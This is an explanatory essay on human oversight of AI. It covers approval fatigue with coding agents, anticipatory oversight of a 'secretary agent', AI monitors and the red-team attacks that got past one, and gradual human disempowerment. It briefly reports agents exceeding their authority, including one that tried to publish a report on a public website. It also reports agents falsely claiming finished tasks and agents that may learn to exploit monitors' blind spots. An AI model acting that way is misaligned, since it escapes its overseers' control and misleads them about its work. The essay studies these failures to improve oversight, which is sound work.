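If each radiologist saw two planted errors per shift, ten radiologists would see 100 in five shifts, enough for a rough estimate of how many the group catches. Harm to patients would take much longer to measure because missed bleeds are rare. Measuring the effect on skill would require a separate comparison with radiologists who kept the old workflow throughout, because changing the schedule for a week doesn't restore a lost skill.

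The results could easily conflict. Radiologists might catch more of the tool's errors while patients at the back of the queue waited too long. The hospital could then hire more staff, or try removing one step at a time. For example, it might drop the written explanations for a month and see whether radiologists still caught as many planted errors.

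## How can people oversee AI agents that act on their own?

The head-scan tool produces one result per scan, so the hospital can hold each report until a radiologist has read it. AI agents rarely offer such a convenient point for a person to check their work. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. It takes an action, observes the result and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times before it finishes.

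*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "secretary agent" that manages the correspondence of a researcher who leads a group. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on anything that needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. The researcher could approve every action, or let the agent run and look at the overall results now and then. The paper argues that neither approach gives her real oversight.

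### Why approving every step breaks down

Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour and the researcher spends one minute checking each. She would spend 40 minutes of every hour checking the work of an agent meant to save her time. Two such agents would require 80 minutes of checking per hour, so she couldn't keep up.

She would also stop reading carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", when people have to click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code is the company's agent for writing software, and for a long time it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence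 that users weren't paying attention. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they could be critical when they had something substantial to judge.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

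The company published these results in an announcement that it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly at reviewing them. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and a developer might be more careful with her own project. But dangerous commands are probably rarer in real work, which might make them easier to miss.

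Even a tireless reviewer who checks actions one at a time would miss harm that comes only from their combination. The secretary agent might send an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked for it. If it does the same for five more people, the researcher's confidential work is circulating, even though she might have approved each message.

### How overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user usually has to supervise it while doing her own work. To judge one request properly, she must remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what the next step might cause. The information she needs is spread across long records, which the agent produces faster than she can read. She may be unable to find out even simple things, such as why the agent chose a particular tool.

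People take shortcuts when overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Deskilling can also make people less able to judge an agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that older automation didn't pose. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If a tired overseer approves whatever sounds confident, training can reward the agent for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer even less attentive. An agent might also learn which failures people often overlook. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't claim that anyone has observed all of it.

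They propose six groups of remedies:

1. **Friction at important moments.** Before approving a risky step, the overseer might have to say what assumption her approval rests on.
2. **Fewer and better decisions.** The agent could finish a set of related changes and present them together, while software checks anything that doesn't require judgment.
3. **Monitoring of the oversight.** Review times that fall while approval rates stay the same may be a sign of fatigue. So may a reviewer who doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.
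4. **Training.** People learn to recognise flagging attention and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
5. **Scheduling.** Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long-running jobs in shifts.
6. **Suitable roles.** Reviewers have the necessary expertise, don't benefit from approving the output, and don't have targets that punish careful checking.

These measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long people take to review each action is workplace surveillance, and a manager who rewards long reviews may get reviewers who leave the window open while doing something else. The last remedy is also hard to apply to personal agents. The researcher wants her inbox cleared, so she benefits from approving her agent's work, but nobody else knows enough to review it. Mitchell and colleagues combined ideas from earlier research with some of their own, and they haven't tested how well the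 whole set works.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only gives people pages to judge, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

Contrary to another objection, better explanations and records would not be enough to solve the problem. They would help, but people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and no screen design makes up for an exhausting shift.

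Finally, some people expect that developers will make AI systems share human aims so reliably that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this is possible, and that the usual training method relies on human approval, which fatigue distorts. This is a good reason to keep oversight for now. Their reply about adaptation is weaker because it relies partly on people's own reports of losing focus. Records of how people use agents offer another way to study adaptation.

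### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code and other agents built on its models in late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Newcomers with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop. Experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers have little reason to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In a sample of interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing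 technical information or correct the agent (32%). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

If that is right, people adapt rather than simply stop paying attention. But Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used Claude to classify many of the interactions. An interruption doesn't show that the user caught the errors that mattered. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who found the agent frustrating may have given up before they became experienced. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because a developer can run the code to see whether it works, while the researcher can't test a declined meeting that way.

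Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. An agent can reduce the burden on its user by asking for help at the right time. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

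### Setting the rules in advance

If people can't follow every action, they can do more before the agent starts and after it finishes. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They build on the work of Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, who divided the supervisor's role into five functions:

1. *Planning* what the machine should do and how.
2. *Teaching* it the plan, which for an agent means writing instructions and choosing settings.
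3. *Monitoring* its work for problems.
4. *Intervening* when necessary.
5. *Learning* from the result how to do better next time.

Agents make monitoring much harder, so Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor put more of her effort into planning, teaching and learning. She writes down the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, and the values it should consider when no rule settles a case. She also lists escalation conditions, under which the agent must stop and hand a decision to her. The agent should then track her distal reasons (her longer-term plans and values) as well as the details of the message in front of it.

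Baum and colleagues think people need to state more of their expectations to an AI agent than to a human assistant, because they can't rely on the agent to pick up unstated ones as an assistant would. A human assistant has learned the customs of the profession, and her manager can ask whether she understands why something matters.

### A week with the secretary agent

The researcher in the example has a duty of confidentiality, a commitment to her students and little time for the press. Suppose she turns these into three rules:

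1. Ask me before sending unpublished work to anyone.
2. Offer students a meeting whenever I have a free slot.
3. Decline unsolicited requests from journalists.

She also tells the agent to consult her if it isn't sure which rule applies.

In the first week, the agent receives 40 meeting requests, 15 of them from students. It declines 12, including 9 from students, so it turns away 60% of the students' requests but only 12% of everyone else's. The students asked at short notice, when collaborators had already taken the free slots. The agent followed the second rule every time and was never unsure, so it didn't consult her. If it had asked her to approve each refusal, she would have seen a full calendar and probably agreed.

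On Friday, she looks at the week's refusals grouped by who made the request. She realises that supervising students matters more to her than her rule implied. She reserves four hours a week for them and adds an escalation condition that requires the agent to ask her before it declines a third student in any week. If this condition had applied in the first week, the agent would have asked her after two refusals instead of making all nine on its own.

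The other rules will need changes too. For example, a long-standing collaborator who is also a journalist may write to the researcher about an article, and the agent will turn him away unless she has anticipated this exception. Baum and colleagues expect such surprises because a reason that settles one case may not apply in another, so they treat the instructions as a draft that the researcher keeps revising.

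At 40 items an hour, the agent handles 1,600 in a 40-hour week. If she read 50 of them at random in her Friday review, there would be about a 75% chance that she saw none of the nine refusals to students. She would have only a 3% chance of finding one particular message that leaked a manuscript, and by then it would be too late to prevent the leak. She needs summaries to find patterns, and an approval step before the agent takes any serious single action.

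But a summary by requester helps the researcher only if she suspects that who is asking matters. Baum and colleagues therefore want affected people to be able to challenge what an agent does. A student who has been refused twice may notice the problem before the researcher does. The researcher also needs a record of the agent's actions, not just its own account of them. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't.

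### Is this only an illusion of control?

A list of rules and a weekly review could satisfy an inspector without having much effect on the agent. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method carries this risk, but argue that it at least lets people recognise empty oversight, because others can compare the rules with the agent's record and demand an explanation.

The researcher can also test whether her rules have any effect by changing one and checking whether the agent acts differently. For example, she could run the first week's requests through a test copy of the agent with the new student rule. If the copy turned away the same nine students, the rule would not be affecting its decisions.

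Baum and colleagues set three technical conditions for this kind of oversight. The system must be able to represent reasons and exceptions, not just a flat list of commands. People must be able to compare its record with the rules in a reasonable time. Revisions must take effect reliably before the next review. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet these conditions in any demanding sense, and they conclude that organisations should delay using any high-risk agent that can't meet them.

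They also admit that the method requires a lot from the supervisor. If the researcher's employer gives her an agent to save time but leaves her no time for Friday's review, she will have rules that she wrote once and never checked.

### Answering without blame

Suppose the researcher's rules were sensible and she reviewed them every week, but the agent still exposed a collaborator's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Matthias would see a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues argue that the researcher is still answerable, using an idea that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, calls strict moral answerability.

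Being answerable, in this sense, means owing certain people an explanation when they ask for one. This answerability is "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault, much as some criminal offences require no intention or negligence. The collaborator may demand reasons, and the researcher must respond. She could justify what happened by showing that her rules were right and the agent did nothing wrong, or she could excuse it by admitting that the rules had a gap and explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known about it. If she can do neither, the collaborator may have grounds to blame her.

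The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that the researcher had an earlier opportunity. She couldn't have foreseen this particular leak, but she knew that an agent with access to her files might leak something, and she could take precautions against leaks in general.

The company that supplies the agent may also be answerable, for instance if the agent ignored a clear rule. Baum and colleagues hold that each party is then fully answerable, so neither can give the collaborator half an explanation and refer them to the other for the rest.

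Strict answerability ensures that someone owes the collaborator a response, which is valuable when everyone would otherwise blame the software. But it doesn't resolve Matthias's worry that nobody could fairly take the blame. It also doesn't determine who should pay for the damage, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. And it could be unfair to an employee whose company chose the agent and dictated most of its rules. She might have to explain decisions that were never hers, while her managers had more opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising agents, so they don't work out how to share answerability within an organisation.

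### How much autonomy should an agent have?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a scheme with five levels of agent autonomy in 2025, which Anthropic lists among the work that informed its study. Each level is named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and uses the agent for help, while an observer watches an agent that runs by itself. As with the older ten-level scale, one agent can be at several levels at once. For example, the researcher approves any message that contains unpublished work but only observes routine replies.

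Mitchell and colleagues object that schemes like this leave out how much mental effort each role takes. An approver has to understand the agent's plan well enough to judge each request, which may be harder than doing the work herself. Giving an agent less autonomy is therefore not always safer. The testers who approved commands one by one nominally had more control than someone who only watches, but after 50 requests they refused only about one dangerous command in 20.

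Singapore's guidance tries to reserve human approval for the decisions that need it most. In January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a framework for organisations that use agents. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should first choose suitable uses and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should then make people accountable by defining checkpoints that need human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. They should also add technical controls, such as testing before use, and inform and train users. IMDA also recommends regular audits of whether human approval is still effective, because it expects automation bias to get worse as agents become more capable.

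Checkpoints could greatly reduce the number of approvals. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions would need approval for two or three of them. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from Claude's classification of single actions. Some reversible actions would also need approval because they could do serious harm before anyone reversed them.

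According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. In Anthropic's data, however, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, probably in part because complex tasks have too many steps for people to approve each one.

Checkpoints also don't catch harm that builds up gradually. None of the nine refusals to students was irreversible or high-stakes, so the agent wouldn't have stopped for any of them. An organisation also needs limits on totals, like the researcher's weekly limit on how many students the agent may turn away. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the framework also recommends supplementing human approval with automated monitoring, which could track these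 totals.

In 2025, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues argued that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as they give up control. Not building these agents has a practical advantage over supervising them, since it doesn't rely on overseers who may get tired and miss mistakes. But partly autonomous agents would still need oversight, and a company could keep its agent in that category by adding an approval button that people press without reading what they're approving.

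Baum and colleagues' proposal to delay using agents is more flexible, because it depends on whether people can oversee a particular agent well enough for a particular use. An organisation could use an agent to sort messages now but wait before letting one manage patients' treatment. Its weakness is that the organisation that wants to use the agent will often decide whether the oversight is good enough.

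### What AI monitors can take over

Agents exceeded their authority in several publicly reported incidents in 2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies have reputational reasons not to publicise less dramatic failures. People can't watch every action an agent takes, so developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI.

In August 2026, Anthropic made such a monitor the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. An AI model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. For example, when one of Anthropic's own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public website, and the monitor stopped it. After three blocks in a row,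 or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission.

In the experiment with planted commands, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused only 6 commands that the monitor would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through, so a person clicking through requests added almost nothing to the monitor for this kind of error.

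However, Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitor blocked safe commands in the experiment, and an overseer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users had chosen the setting themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

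Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed artificial attacks to get past Anthropic's monitor and found weaknesses in it. Anthropic then improved the monitor, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figures aren't estimates of how often the monitor fails in ordinary use.

Even a good monitor lets many errors through if there are enough agents. Suppose a company's agents run a million commands a week and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A monitor that catches 89% of the dangerous commands would miss 110 every week. That is much better than the 864 that would get past people as inattentive as the testers, but the company must still limit what those 110 commands can damage, for example by keeping backups and denying the agents access to its most important systems.

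A monitor may also have the same blind spots as the agent. Reid and colleagues point out that AI systems used as judges can make the same mistakes as the systems they evaluate, or agree with them too readily. An agent trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to exploit the monitor's weaknesses instead of behaving better. Some monitors also rely on an agent's written reasoning, which doesn't always match what the agent does.

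People therefore still have to decide what the monitor should block and check whether it does. The monitor on the secretary agent could stop the agent from emailing a manuscript to a stranger, but wouldn't block nine polite refusals unless someone had specified that students matter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Human reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest two tests. One is to plant errors, and the other is to compare reviewers' decisions under a normal workload with the judgments of experts given plenty of time on the same real cases from the past. They also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo its actions.

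Their most important proposal is to set a maximum number of reviews per person. When requests exceed that limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Suppose a reviewer can properly study ten irreversible actions an hour. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, she can oversee agents that together take 1,250 actions an hour. If the agents work faster, their requests should wait until she or a colleague has time to read them.

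## Can many separate handovers add up to a loss of human control?

A company that makes its AI agents wait for a human reviewer may lose business to one that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small responses to such pressure could leave people with no real influence over the economy, culture or government. In this scenario, no AI system has to seize power, and each may do exactly what its users ask.

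### How influence could slip away

The argument has four main steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. Replacing a person with AI often makes sense to whoever makes the decision, because the AI is cheaper, faster or better.
3. Companies and countries that hold back fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant ones follow.
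4. As institutions need people less, strikes, boycotts and votes lose their force. People lose control without ever deciding to give it up.

Suppose the managers of the hospital with the head-scan tool tell its radiologists to spend only 30 seconds on each scan. If the radiologists threaten to stop work, the managers have to negotiate because the scans would go unread. Once the tool can clear scans without them, the managers can ignore the threat, even if they bought the tool only to shorten the queue. The same change would matter far more in a police force, because a ruler with automated weapons could fire on a peaceful crowd without needing officers to obey the order.

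The first step is a claim about history, so it can be checked against evidence. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for work has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. These figures show how much the economy depends on people, but not that it serves them for that reason. Rentier states, whose governments get their revenue from oil or other natural wealth instead of taxing their citizens' work, are a better test. These governments can often ignore citizens' political demands and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

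*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in politics. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence. But oil doesn't determine how a country is governed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil wealth didn't generally make countries more authoritarian over time.

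The second step is also empirical, since we can observe what companies hand over and why. There is less evidence for the third. At Anthropic, AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. People are still necessary there, but the waiting gives a company a reason to ask them less often. Nobody has measured how often companies that keep people involved lose out overall, and a company whose unsupervised agents make expensive mistakes may lose out too. People working alone may first have to compete with people working with AI, and Sharma and colleagues warn that such teams could win even if the AI had distorted their members' values.

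The fourth step is a forecast, since no society has ever managed without human work and nobody has seen how institutions would behave in one that did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that people would lose the skills they needed to take command again, which could make the change hard to reverse.

### Could ownership, votes and laws protect people?

People without jobs might still have power if they owned the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital or a basic income could keep people rich, but doubt that it would keep them influential. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows the danger of owning the wrong assets, so it applies less to a public fund that bought shares in each new industry on everyone's behalf. Citizens would still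 need some way to control the fund's managers and a state willing to enforce their claims.

Voting could also protect people who don't work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies usually treat them well, in part because so many of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that workers still staff the government. We don't know what would happen if nearly everyone did as little paid work as pensioners do.

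Their own reply is that elections could continue but mean less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is, and a government with automated police would have less to fear from protests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the distinction between formal authority and effective influence to whole societies. But it says that dependence on AI doesn't have to end in disempowerment, and it calls the loss permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country that could still vote to rehire its judges would not have lost its influence permanently.

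A government could also tax AI companies and share the money among its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies could also use their wealth to influence the government, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Finally, AI might give citizens more power. It could explain a 900-page bill to a voter, help a tenant without a lawyer challenge an official decision, or negotiate for thousands of workers at once. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" of this kind as one remedy. But governments and large companies will have AI too, and probably more of it. If laws became so complicated that nobody could use them without AI, citizens would also depend on whoever supplied it. It is unclear whether AI will do more to strengthen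 citizens or to weaken them, and the answer depends partly on who can afford good systems.

All of this assumes that AI will eventually be able to replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If progress stalled while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

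### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson described a related danger in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The name comes from Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks developers, managers and policymakers are too attracted to the goal of matching human abilities. A machine that matches a worker can replace her, and she then loses bargaining power to whoever owns the machine. This is a trap because people who have lost their power are badly placed to change the arrangement. If the machine instead lets her do something she couldn't do before, her employer still needs her.

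He also argues that imitation limits what society can gain. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of pots and tunics but no vaccines.

Economists call it automation when a machine takes over a task from workers, and augmentation when it makes workers more productive. The difference affects who gets the money. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, who stress that these aren't forecasts. In their model, when a task is fully automated, all the wages once paid for it go to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, AI automates about half of all cognitive work, GDP ends up 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%.

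Suppose GDP would have been 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132.4. Workers as a group get 45.2% of that, or 59.8, which is about what they would have earned without AI. Owners get 72.6, so the whole gain goes to them.

The trouble with the distinction is that one tool can do both. Imagine that ten people each answer 100 customer enquiries a day, and an AI assistant lets each of them answer 150. The company needs

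workers = enquiries ÷ enquiries per worker.

If it still gets 1,000 enquiries, it needs only seven people. If the faster service attracts 1,500, it needs all ten, and with 1,800 it needs twelve. The assistant augments every worker who stays, but demand determines whether it replaces the others.

*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) cites a study in which an early AI assistant for customer support raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. The assistant passed on what experienced workers knew, which helped novices but may also have made the experienced workers easier to replace.

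The result also depends on how a company organises the work. Espinal Maya models the benefit of AI to workers as a function of the amount of AI and the design of the workplace, including who has the authority to act on the AI's advice or override it. Two firms with the same AI can get very different results. He argues that firms invest too little in good arrangements, partly because trained workers may leave for a competitor, and can get stuck in an "automation trap". His data offer only weak support, because they come from a 2019–2020 survey of Colombian manufacturers that links good management in general to innovation and did not measure how people worked with AI.

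### How people use AI now

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude as automated or augmenting. A conversation counts as automated if the user hands over a task ("translate this document") or only asks for changes to the result. It counts as augmenting if the user develops the work with Claude, has Claude check it, or learns something.

PPC Land reports that 53% of conversations on the Claude website were augmenting rather than automated in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software automate more. Anthropic's *Economic Index* put the automated share of such uses at 77% in 2025. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, although PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

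In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median conversation for writing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products but a single prompt in Claude Code. In a survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated more were more optimistic about their jobs and reported learning just as much as others, but Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills without noticing.

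These categories describe how someone talks to Claude, which may have little to do with what happens to jobs. A senior engineer who develops code with Claude counts as augmented, even if her company then never hires a junior colleague. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company produced more code per person as it adopted AI agents, while junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly reports few layoffs but reduced hiring.

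In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

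Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using its own AI and internal records, such as Slack messages, to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that such ratings have no standard method and that the company isn't claiming Claude can build its successor alone.

Neither the Economic Index split nor the 26% figure measures whether supervisors catch mistakes, whether people could take the work back, or who receives the gains. They also don't measure how much influence citizens have over companies and governments, which is the subject of the gradual disempowerment argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how hard legislation is for people to understand.

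### Steering, reserving and slowing

Governments could make it more profitable to employ people. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at over 25% but software and equipment at about 5%. A company could therefore save money by automating a job even if the machine did it no better. Lower taxes on wages would reduce this incentive without officials having to decide which tools replace workers and which help them.

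A token tax, which charges for the small pieces of text that AI models process, doesn't make that distinction either. A radiologist who asks an AI for a second opinion would pay it, and so would a hospital that had replaced her with AI. The tax could also make the state depend on AI for its revenue, as rentier states depend on oil. *Position* therefore recommends passing it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, but a later government could still keep the money. In the extreme scenario for 2030, compensating people would also take about 9% of GDP, and Korinek and colleagues write that transfers of that size "have no precedent".

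Public research funders could favour AI that makes people more capable, for example by testing how well radiologists perform with a tool instead of how well the tool performs alone. This would influence what developers build, but a hospital could still use the resulting tool to cut staff.

Reserving some public decisions for people addresses the first step of the argument more directly. A parliament could require human judges for criminal verdicts and human officers for any use of force. Apart from the moral case for human choice, this would keep the state dependent on people who can refuse. A human signature alone would offer little protection, so the law would also have to require people to do the reasoning, and the state would have to pay for enough trained people to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more a limit costs, the more tempting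 it is to get around it.

Competitive pressure is easier to resist when rivals hold back together. After a long strike in 2023, Hollywood's major studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. The agreement covered all of them, so none had to fear that the others would gain an advantage by ignoring it. But the writers could win it only because the studios still needed them, which is a reason to make such agreements early.

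Countries have no equivalent of a union to bargain for them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries held back, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. Industry and political leaders also disagree about whether to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and President Trump rejected new rules.

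That dispute was mainly about how fast to develop AI. A society can also decide how fast to adopt the systems it already has, often one profession at a time. A medical regulator, for example, could let hospitals clear head scans without a radiologist only after a successful trial, and only while enough radiologists remained in practice to take the work back.
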